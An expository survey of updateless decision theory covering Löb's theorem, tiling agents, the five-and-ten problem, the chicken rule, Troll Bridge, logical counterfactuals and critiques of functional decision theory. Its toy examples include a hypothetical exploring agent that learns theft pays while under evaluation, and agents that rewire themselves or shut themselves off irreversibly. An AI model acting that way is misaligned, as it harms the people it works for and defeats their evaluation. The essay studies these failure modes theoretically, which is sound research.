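LessWrong's *tiling agents* page calls this the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. For example, we can add to ordinary arithmetic an axiom that everything it proves is true, then another that everything the enlarged system proves is true, and so on until there are five extra axioms. An agent with all five can trust a successor with four, which can trust one with three. The fifth successor has only ordinary arithmetic, and its own successor must have even weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the same decline as a sequence of successively weaker theories.

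One way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor less authority. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes between approving a particular action and giving another agent general permission to act. If the successor may think but not act, the original agent has to approve only particular conclusions, which is easier. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits.

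Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless chain of agents whose axioms never fall below a chosen strength. Kosoy adapted one such method, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, to her version of UDT. The method adds an unknown number, κ, to the axioms, and each agent trusts proofs in which κ is one lower. No agent can prove an upper limit on κ, so it can't plan to be safe only until κ reaches zero. Kosoy proved that her agent could approve such a chain, but said that combining the method with UDT raised questions she didn't fully understand.

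The obstacle extends beyond machines that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

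The obstacle applies directly to proof-based UDT, but Dai's versions use probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may also lose less by giving up proof than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities for its observations and the reliability of its memory, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

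### Does UDT have a reason to rewrite itself?

Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle but doesn't show that a UDT agent will trust its later self. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for UDT. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

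Suppose a robot can rewire itself on Monday so that it will turn left on Tuesday. It could instead pretend to rewire itself on Monday and then choose to turn left on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so the two plans have the same utility. UDT1.1 considers every policy, including the one that pretends, so it never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

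They find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles both days' choices in one calculation, so on Monday there is no later decision for the robot to trust. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, under which an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

UDT1.0 is a better test, since it leaves Tuesday's choice until Tuesday. But it can also settle for the $10 in the game with the simulated twin, which gives it a reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT1.0 doesn't prefer to modify itself if it never faces a trap of this kind, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then give a proof in which Monday's agent reasons about Tuesday's decision:

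1. Rewiring itself to turn left on Tuesday is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then choosing left on Tuesday.
2. Turning left can't be worth more than the best action available on Tuesday.
3. Monday's agent knows that Tuesday's agent will follow UDT1.0. It expects the result to be worth at least as much as the best action it could fix in advance.
4. So Monday's agent has nothing to gain by forcing Tuesday's choice.

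The theorem relies heavily on the third step, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The theorem also requires that the agent's choices on different days fit together, and that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't force a further modification.

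The theorems also don't cover damage or losses caused by thinking. They assume that the hardware runs the program faithfully and that every modification works as intended, which excludes both the lightning strike and a soldering mistake. A robot that loses 36 by thinking for three hours has a reason to rewire itself, but only because its payoff depends on how it thinks, which the fairness assumption rules out. The theorems therefore give conditions under which UDT has no reason to change itself, but they don't show that it can improve itself safely. A successor more intelligent than its builder remains the harder problem that Demski and Garrabrant described.

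A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in the third step. For example, if Monday's agent undervalues Tuesday's choice by at most 3, any preference it has for rewiring itself is also at most 3. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision many times and learns from the results. Under further conditions, the average strength of its preference for modifying itself falls to zero.

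An average can hide rare but serious errors. If the agent's preference for modification is 10 on rounds 10, 100 and 1,000 and zero on all others, the average over the first thousand rounds is only 0.03. But the agent might rewire itself on any of those three rounds, and one irreversible change could ruin it.

The paper's strongest result requires the agent to keep trying every relevant combination of ordinary actions. The agent doesn't have to rewire itself to do this, because it can instead act as if it had, which looks the same from outside. But it can't learn about a fatal anvil this way, because the first trial would destroy it. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor has a separate system for forming beliefs, as a newly built machine well might.

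Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of a UDT agent could improve the theorems. On MATS's *Abram Demski* page, which describes the research he offers to supervise, Demski says he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He is studying trust between agents that do update on their observations, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI.

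## How can an agent ask what would happen if its program did something else?

UDT compares actions by supposing, for each one, that the agent's program returns it. But fixed code returns only one output on a given input, so all the other suppositions contradict the code. They are logically impossible, unlike a mistaken belief about yesterday's weather, which could have been true.

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor illustrates the difficulty with a robot that learns its own source code, a program called A. The robot believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed up to that moment, and A returns X. To say that it could have done Y, the robot has to describe a world in which A returns Y on the same observations. Such a world is logically impossible, like one in which 123 times 456 is 56,089 instead of 56,088.

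A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed program returned an output it doesn't actually return. Logic alone can't separate sensible counterfactuals from silly ones, because anything follows from a contradiction. Probability theory has a similar difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is zero divided by zero when the agent is certain it won't take that action.

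Slepnev's proof-searching agent avoids this problem because it can't discover its own output until its search is over. This protection is fragile, since a slightly different agent can settle its output too early and choose badly.

### The five-and-ten problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and an agent may take one of them. Its utility is the number of dollars it takes, so the world-program simply returns the agent's output. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows both programs and still gets this wrong:

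```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for each proof of up to N symbols:
        if it proves "(agent() == 5 implies world() == x) and
                      (agent() == 10 implies world() == y)" with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If N is large enough, Löb's theorem implies that the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 isn't better.

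Löb's theorem applies to formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can express statements about their own proofs. For any sentence P, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The quoted statement means that a proof of P can be trusted, so the system can prove its own trustworthiness only for sentences that it proves anyway. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) stresses that the theorem's condition is about what the system can prove about itself, which may be less than what people outside believe about it.

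The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves "if P is provable, then P" but does not prove P. Adding "P is false" as a new axiom then creates no contradiction. The enlarged system can prove that the original system doesn't prove P, since P is false, and therefore that the enlarged system is itself consistent, which contradicts Gödel's result.

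In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, or finds another proof of the same form first. Either way, it returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
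4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof contains no error, and its conclusion that taking the $10 "yields 0" is true. It is spurious only in that the conclusion is true because the agent never takes the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent would find the same proof again.

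Because N is finite, the sixth step needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates one. Suppose the system proves, for every limit k above some value, that a proof of a certain statement in at most k symbols would make that statement true. Then such a proof exists for every sufficiently large k. How large k must be is an open problem on Levine's list, so the theorem doesn't establish how long the agent could search before it started taking the wrong bill.

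Löb's theorem can also help agents. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a proof that they both cooperate would make them do so. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked such results with the proof checker Lean. For both FairBot and the five-and-ten agent, a proof brings about what it proves, and whether the outcome is good depends on what the programmer told the agent to look for. If the programmer of the five-and-ten agent had made taking $5 the default and taking $10 the response to a proof, the same argument would have led the agent to take the $10.

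Slepnev's original agent avoids the trap if its limit is high enough, because it collects all its proofs before acting. If it could prove two different utilities for an action, it would take that action, so proving both "$10 yields 0" and the obvious "$10 yields 10" would lead it to take the $10. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds can still fall into the trap.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev builds an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. If the program supplies a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, but the program searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. If it found one, the agent would take action 1 and so make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the program does find such a proof. A mathematical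 intuition module that returned only valid arguments could therefore lead an agent to a bad action.

This can happen even if no one intends it. Suppose the world-program does a long calculation before it returns the 10. An ordinary proof that action 2 is better has to follow that calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, because it relies on the agent never taking action 2. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

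### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's repair is a rule that people in the field call playing chicken with the universe. Before it compares utilities, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells the agent whether a statement has a proof of any length at all. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), his agent works in three steps:

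1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it.
2. Otherwise, for each action, the agent finds a utility that the system proves will follow from that action. If it can't find one for every action, it gives up.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest utility.

Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the system proved that taking the $10 yields 0. It also proves, from the world's code, that taking the $10 yields 10. Together these prove that the agent won't take the $10. By its rule, the agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only true statements, so this can't happen. The agent therefore finds only the utilities 5 and 10, and it takes the $10. Its output is still fixed, but the rule prevents the system from proving what that output is.

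Nesov defended the rule years later, in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). He argued that an agent can respond to the result of analyzing its own code, as it can to any other result, and that it needs a response ready for every result the analysis might give. If it responds to "you take the $5" by taking the $10, an accurate analysis can't end in "you take the $5".

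The rule runs into problems on real machines, which have no halting oracle. Slepnev observed that if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length, the limit is an arbitrary constant that the world-program doesn't determine. The agent may then miss a proof about its own action and still find a spurious one. In Garrabrant's example, a theorem prover never proves "I take 5" but does prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and uses that to complete the Löbian argument.

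In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) objects that the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

One might hope to do without the rule by choosing a better order of search. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action it asks about the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove. Suppose it begins with 0 for the $10 bill and with 5 for the $5 bill:

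1. Suppose the system proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.
2. It then also proves that taking the $10 yields 0, since anything follows from a false supposition.
3. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10 bill. It records 5 for the $5 bill, and takes the $5.
4. So if there is a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

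The agent can avoid this problem by starting with the highest possible utility for every action. A proof that the agent won't take an action would then assign that action the highest utility, so the agent would take the action it had proved it wouldn't take. This is a form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

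Dai's own agent uses probabilities, and one candidate for his mathematical intuition module is a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm Demski used to choose a policy quickly. Levine describes it as a market in sentences. A sentence's price on a given day is the algorithm's probability that the sentence is true, and a slow deductive process keeps proving more sentences. By definition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited sum can make an unlimited profit. For example, about one in ten digits of π is a 7. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digits it hadn't yet calculated, a trader could make an unlimited profit by selling, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

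Dai had nothing like logical induction in 2009. It gives an agent sensible probabilities for what a program will do long before anyone can prove the answer. But to compare two actions, the agent needs prices for bets such as "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", and the market cancels that bet if the agent takes the $5. Suppose one very rich trader keeps betting that the $10 would yield nothing, and pushes the price to match. The agent trusts the price and takes the $5, so the trader gets its money back. The trader can repeat this every day without losing anything, so the definition of a logical inductor doesn't rule it out, and the agent can go on taking the $5 forever.

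An agent that is uncertain of its own actions can avoid dividing by zero and still misjudge the alternatives. A common suggestion is that every real agent has this uncertainty, if only because hardware can fail. *Embedded Agency* replies with the case of an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it right, but an agent in that condition would do badly at everything else too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a healthy agent would get 5 from the left path and 10 from the right, but a damaged agent gets 0. If only damaged agents ever go right, the expected utility given "right" is 0, so the agent still goes left.

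The agent must sometimes go right while it is working properly. The usual method is exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration makes the agent take the $10 occasionally, which settles the trader's bets. The trader loses money each time, and the price recovers.

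Exploration is dangerous because one random action may be irreversible. Garrabrant mentions an agent that explores by shutting itself off. He also considers an agent that almost never explores but simulates worlds in which it did and learns from them. This works only if nothing else in the environment learns from the simulated worlds.

Exploration also misleads an agent when someone is predicting its behavior. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go well, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not punish a single lapse. The agent would then learn from its random thefts that stealing is worthwhile, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

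The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that its logical inductor assigned to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get nearly $105 each time. But on any single occasion the inductor has already set the probability, so a random switch to the $10 always brings $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with little more than $10.

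### Troll Bridge

Another idea was to separate sensible logical counterfactuals from silly ones by proof length, on the theory that the real consequences of a false supposition have shorter proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this idea with a world where every action pays 5 except action 1, which pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski retells this kind of problem as a story and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

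An agent wants to cross a bridge. Getting across is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the version with probabilities, the agent has its own chicken rule: if it gives an action a probability of zero, it takes that action. Otherwise it maximises expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as a dumb reason. The agent can then reason as follows:

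1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can't have done so for the expected utility, which is −10 against 0 for wading.
3. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent wades.

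If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for a dumb reason, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the agent doesn't weigh that risk, because it is certain that crossing would set off the explosion. It would still wade if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit of utility. Demski also describes a version in which the agent acts only on proofs and the troll sets off the explosion if the agent's logic is inconsistent. He accepts that agent's decision to wade, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent, and objects only to its certainty about the explosion.

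The chicken rule makes the argument possible. It ensures that the agent can consistently suppose taking each action, but in some cases the only consistent way to suppose crossing is that the agent crosses because it had "proved" that it wouldn't. If crossing for that reason leads to a bad outcome, crossing looks terrible to the agent. Exploration has the same weakness if the troll also counts random crossings as dumb. According to Demski, a logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. A simpler learning agent that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it is confident enough at the start.

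One reader thought the agent was sane to fear the troll, because a proof-searching agent that crosses must in effect have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player who thinks "I would only make that move if I had gone mad, so the rest of my game would be terrible" will avoid the move without examining it, and the move looks mad only because the player avoids it. Another reader suggested that an onlooker who saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the onlooker's reasoning while it is still deciding.

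The troll punishes a way of reaching a decision rather than the decision itself, so the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition, and Demski allows that it may be too hard. It can still expose a bad belief, because the agent reasons as though its decision to cross could make arithmetic inconsistent or its own thinking unsound. But giving up the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls.

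### Changing the source code instead

Taylor had earlier held that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, the agent is uncertain what it will do, considers what each action would imply, and chooses. Proof-based UDT works this way, so the view has the same problem with spurious proofs. It also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer with more computing time may already know that every rejected action was impossible.

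Taylor now prefers to let the source code vary, because one program can't produce two different policies. If the robot had done Y after seeing that its code was A, its policy would have been different. Its code would then have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B instead of A. This approach, which Taylor calls policy-dependent source code, avoids the impossible world in which A returns Y. Taylor argues that an agent that reasons this way doesn't need the chicken rule. The agent can accept a proof that program A takes the $5 and still ask what would happen if it took the $10, because it would then be running a different program.

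This approach gives up the ordinary order of cause and effect, because what the robot sees when it reads its code in the morning depends on what it would do in the afternoon. If it supposes that its code is B, it should also suppose that its programmers wrote B, and that something earlier led them to write it. Taylor accepts this, and expects the chain of causes to lead back to different random events, different starting conditions or different laws of physics.

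Demski replied that such a world may be too different to be useful. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always paid 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite all that experience. The most probable universe containing such a program might be very different from the real one, and going right might well pay 100 there. The agent would then go right because of a payoff that exists only in the imagined universe. Demski roughly estimated that if a tenth of the universes containing such exceptional programs looked very attractive, the agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time.

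Taylor answered that every alternative here is strange. It is easier to imagine that an agent that seems to maximise its money has other preferences, or is not a maximiser at all, than to imagine a true maximiser taking the smaller sum. By the end of the exchange, Demski found the proposal more plausible but still thought his objection held. The objection is damaging because it concerns an easy choice that the agent has made many times, where even a crude learner would do well.

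A commenter proposed changing the program as little as possible, so that the alternative is like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The imagined universe then stays close to the real one. But Taylor had already pointed out that a special case inserted into the code is the kind of stupid reason for acting that a troll could punish.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives up looking for a correct procedure. He treats beliefs about untaken actions as subjective, as many people treat probabilities, and looks for the few rules that would keep them coherent. A proof that "crossing implies an explosion" then need not change what the agent expects to happen if it crosses the bridge, so it can cross anyway, which blocks the Troll Bridge argument. Demski claims that such an agent can also handle the five-and-ten problem. But his rules are weak. The main one is that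 if the agent believes an action would have some result, and takes the action, it must also accept the result. An agent that never takes the $10 could believe that taking it yields nothing without breaking that rule, so something else has to give it better beliefs.

### Not updating on mathematics

Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities after seeing how a coin has landed. Mathematical facts raise a harder question, because an agent learns them by thinking. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, counterlogical mugging is a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of a mathematical constant replaces the coin. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π, with even in place of heads and odd in place of tails. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half, so paying is the better plan, as it was with the coin. Once the agent has calculated that the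 digit is even, a world where it is odd is contradictory. To go on paying, the agent has to keep using its probabilities from before the calculation.

Logical updatelessness means choosing in this way for all mathematical knowledge. It is hard to decide how far back to go. An agent that never learned any mathematics would have no good beliefs about what its own code does, or about which other programs give the same output, and UDT depends on those beliefs. Demski argued against Taylor that connecting source code to behaviour takes real reasoning, and that an agent that has done this reasoning has already updated on its results. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that never see any theorems, and ends with less confidence that an agent can be updateless about everything.

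*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why coins are easier for UDT than digits. The toy models of UDT assume an agent that knows all of logic from the start. Such an agent never gets smarter, so it can choose a complete policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. An agent that learns logic becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't list a response to every theorem it might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program to run later and hand control to something it doesn't understand. It therefore faces the problem of trusting a more intelligent successor, which in this case is its own later self.

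In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposed a compromise in which a logical inductor is run briefly and then picks the policy. The inductor must still be uncertain about what the agent will do, so that its probabilities for a predictor's forecast can vary with the agent's choice. Someone has to decide how long to run it, because a run that is too long may already have worked out the digit of π, while one that is too short picks the policy using poor beliefs that the agent may be stuck with. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) calls this second danger a trapped prior, and suggests that because of it, updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments.

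### Is this the Cartesian boundary again?

Anyone describing the five-and-ten problem can immediately say what each bill is worth. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is easy only from outside, because the person describing the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, and can imagine filling the hole with different agents. Most of the difficulty lies in making that division. UDT also treats the agent's output as a free variable and works out how the rest of the universe depends on it, so it arguably redraws the Cartesian boundary, this time through logic.

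An exchange between Garrabrant and a reader shows how easily such a boundary slips in. The reader proposed an agent that always keeps an infinitesimal doubt about what it will do. It looks for a formula that gives its utility in terms of p, its probability of taking the $10. Garrabrant gave this agent a twin with the same code, and a checker that pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the twins act alike, so its utility is 5 + 5p. But it might also prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the $5, which makes its utility 5 − 5p. With two conflicting formulas it falls back on its default, the $5, and so does the twin, which makes the second proof correct. The agent had doubts about itself but none about its twin, and Garrabrant concluded that the proposal depended on a separation between agent and environment that someone had "snuck in". (The reader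 answered that the twin has the same doubts, so the agent can't prove exactly what it will do.)

Defenders of UDT can reply that every theory of choice needs a step like this. Choosing means comparing several options, only one of which will happen, so a theory can't recommend one without supposing that the agent does something it won't do. AIXI tries out different actions in its formula. Causal decision theory intervenes on the physical act, and timeless decision theory intervenes on the result of a computation. People also consider actions they won't take, and often do it badly. Demski points out that someone who knows he will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about what would happen otherwise, such as that he would have to be blind to take the $5. These beliefs do no harm because they concern the option he is right to reject.

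The reply justifies supposing a different output, but the agent must still work out what else would be different. AIXI avoids that question because its designer fixed in advance the one place where its actions enter the world. UDT's designer doesn't fix that place, which is how UDT can recognise a copy of itself in another programming language, but it then has to know which other mathematical facts should change along with its output. When the agent supposes that its program returns 10 instead of 5, a translation of that program should also return 10, but the laws of arithmetic should stay the same. Nobody has found a general rule for deciding which facts should change, and in the Troll Bridge problem the agent wrongly treats the consistency of arithmetic as one of them.

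## How does the agent identify itself, and over which worlds does it hold a prior?

Even an agent with perfect logical counterfactuals would have to know which worlds to apply them to, and where in those worlds its decision makes a difference. Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Naturalized induction* that causal and evidential decision theory face a version of this problem that logical theories such as UDT escape. Both standard theories evaluate an action using the probabilities of different worlds, updated on the agent's observations. An agent that is part of the world can't update this way until it knows which worlds contain something that has made its observations.

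Oesterheld imagines five world-models, perhaps cellular automata like the Game of Life, each with a prior probability of one fifth. After making an observation, the agent rules out three of the worlds, two because they contain no agents and one because no agent in it makes that observation. It gives the other two a probability of one half each. In one of these, the only agent making the observation takes action A, and in the other, the only such agent takes action B. An evidential agent that takes A can therefore be certain that it is in the first of these two worlds. If that world has a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 4 (invented numbers), the agent takes A.

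To rule out three of the five worlds, the agent first had to determine which worlds contained an agent with its observations. This is easy for a world that contains only rocks, but in general it requires a bridge hypothesis, and Oesterheld doubts that any such hypothesis is objectively correct.

Dai's UDT agent never rules out a world. Unlike an evidential agent, which treats its action as evidence about which world is real, it considers what its output changes within each world. If the five histories in this example are finished records, its output changes nothing in them. With the three other worlds worth 0, the average is (10 + 4)/5 = 2.8 for either action, so the agent is indifferent.

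Oesterheld's button problems show that whether you should press a button can depend on which agents count as you. One of them has two possible worlds, each with one agent and one button. The two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button adds 1 to utility in world 1 and subtracts 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is you. If the agent in world 2 also counts as you, you can't tell which world is real, and with equal priors pressing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If it doesn't, your observations rule out world 2, and pressing has an expected utility of 1.

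A UDT agent needs to know only how its output affects the other agent's. If returning "press" raises the chance that the other agent presses by $q$, the gain from pressing is $0.5 - 25q$, so the agent presses if $q$ is below 2%. It doesn't have to decide whether the two agents share an experience. Oesterheld observes that two different sorting methods always give the same output, though their inner workings differ, so matching outputs can't establish matching experiences. Because UDT needs only the outputs, his exemption holds for observations, but the agent still has to find $q$.

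Oesterheld gives evidential decision theory a similar exemption. He adds a fictional, non-physical copy of the agent, a "logical zombie", to every world and has the agent pretend to be that copy. No observation can then rule out a world, and the agent affects real events only through their correlations with the copy's choice. As a result, the agent never presses the button, even if world 2 obviously contains nothing that runs its decision theory. Causal decision theory can't use this approach, because a copy with no physical effects would have no reason to prefer any action.

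Dai commented that the original UDT already worked this way. He had intended it as a variant of evidential decision theory in which the "action" is the fact that this source code implements this policy. Oesterheld answered that UDT leaves its mathematical intuition module unspecified, while his own variant would be easy to specify, "assuming a solution to naturalized induction". This is a large assumption, because his proposal was meant to avoid that problem.

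### Which programs count as the agent?

In Newcomb's problem, Dai's notion of logical consequences covers a predictor that calls the agent's program, S, one that runs an equivalent program, and one whose program agrees with S on only some inputs. His agent doesn't have to decide whether such a predictor counts as a copy of itself. It works out how much more likely the large box is to contain $1 million if S returns "take only the large box". With $1,000 in the small box, an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points makes taking only the large box the better choice.

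But a predictor may know only a fact that correlates with the choice, such as the agent's nationality. Dai's logical consequences don't cover this statistical correlation unless the fact is also logically connected to what S returns.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares developed, relies more heavily on a shared algorithm. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm and suppose that all its instantiations vary together. William MacAskill objects to this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks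 FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Demski replied that there may be a logical connection even here. Perhaps a tenth of Scots take both boxes partly because they grew up with a certain fairy tale. If one of them decided differently, the rest of that tenth might too. But the connection may still be too weak to affect the prediction. If 70% of Scots take one box and the predictor bases its prediction on what most Scots do, raising the figure to 80% doesn't change the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. Demski is content for FDT to give that answer when the predictor is so crude.

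The essay *Functional Decision Theory* (2026), subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", asks what would happen to the algorithm of one's brother, or of a nearly exact copy, if one's own returned something else. A supporter of FDT might answer with the ordinary conditional probability that the other program does something, given that one's own does it. The essay argues that this turns FDT into an updateless evidential theory, which would take one box even if the predictor only tested for a gene correlated with taking both, a result that supporters of FDT don't want.

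This argument is less of a problem for Dai, because he intended an evidential theory from the start. There is also a partial reply to it. If the gene works by influencing which program a person has, an agent that already knows its own program learns little more about the gene from its choice.

The essay has a harder case, though, in which two predictors are each right 99.9% of the time and make the same mistakes. One tests for the gene and the other simulates the agent. The first box holds $3,000 if the predictor forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and the second holds $1,000. If the forecast depends on the choice, taking one box is worth $2,997 on average and taking both is worth $1,003. If the forecast is independent of the choice, taking both is always worth $1,000 more. An FDT agent would take one box when the predictor uses the simulation and both when it uses the gene.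 Yet if both predictors send a signal, and the first to arrive determines what goes in the first box, it can hardly matter whose signal arrives first.

Dai's formula allows a mathematical intuition module to hold fixed either the match between the two forecasts or the gene. Holding the match fixed would lead the agent to take one box in both cases, while holding the gene fixed would lead it to behave as an FDT agent does.

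### Is there a fact about what a machine computes?

MacAskill's deeper objection is that physical facts don't determine which algorithm a system runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then takes its negative. If the foreign convention is the reverse, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. The physical facts about the machines don't determine which reading is correct. By the same reasoning, they don't determine whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, so FDT recommends taking one box on one reading and both boxes on another.

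The calculators are only a weak objection to UDT, because Dai doesn't require the other program to be the same as S. Suppose a predictor's screen shows 2 when S returns 1, and 1 when S returns 2. The machine that fills the boxes allows for the reversal and puts the million in the large box when the screen shows 2. The agent can work out that the large box will be full if S returns 1, so it doesn't matter what the number on the screen means.

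MacAskill expected the difficulty to affect any account of how one system's output depends on another's. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's states. If the rules for matching are loose enough, a great many systems run a great many programs at once. He suggested that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm returned a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too.

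A defender of UDT can answer that in such a case the computation comes entirely from the matching. To find S in a year of steel prices, someone would have to run S first and then pair each of its steps with a day's price. If S had returned something else, the pairing would have to change, but the prices could stay the same. This answer assumes that we may hold the economy fixed while supposing a different output for S. Whether we may do so is part of the problem of logical counterfactuals, so for UDT the objection raises that problem again rather than a new one.

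Demski agreed that a good account shouldn't allow an unrelated process to count as the agent's algorithm. He said he needs facts about computation anyway, to answer questions such as which organisms suffer, and that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, as a Bayesian's prior is. Oesterheld shares MacAskill's doubt, and a commenter objected that if there is no fact about which algorithms exist, there is no fact about which agents exist, and so no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld was inclined to accept this, and suggested that decision theories may be like axioms in having no further justification.

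*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) admits that FDT's definitions may have problems, and sketches a version designed to avoid the difficulties raised by MacAskill and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. It also argues that when a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in other circumstances, the decision becomes something like a game, as it does with a blackmailer.

### An agent that doesn't know its own code

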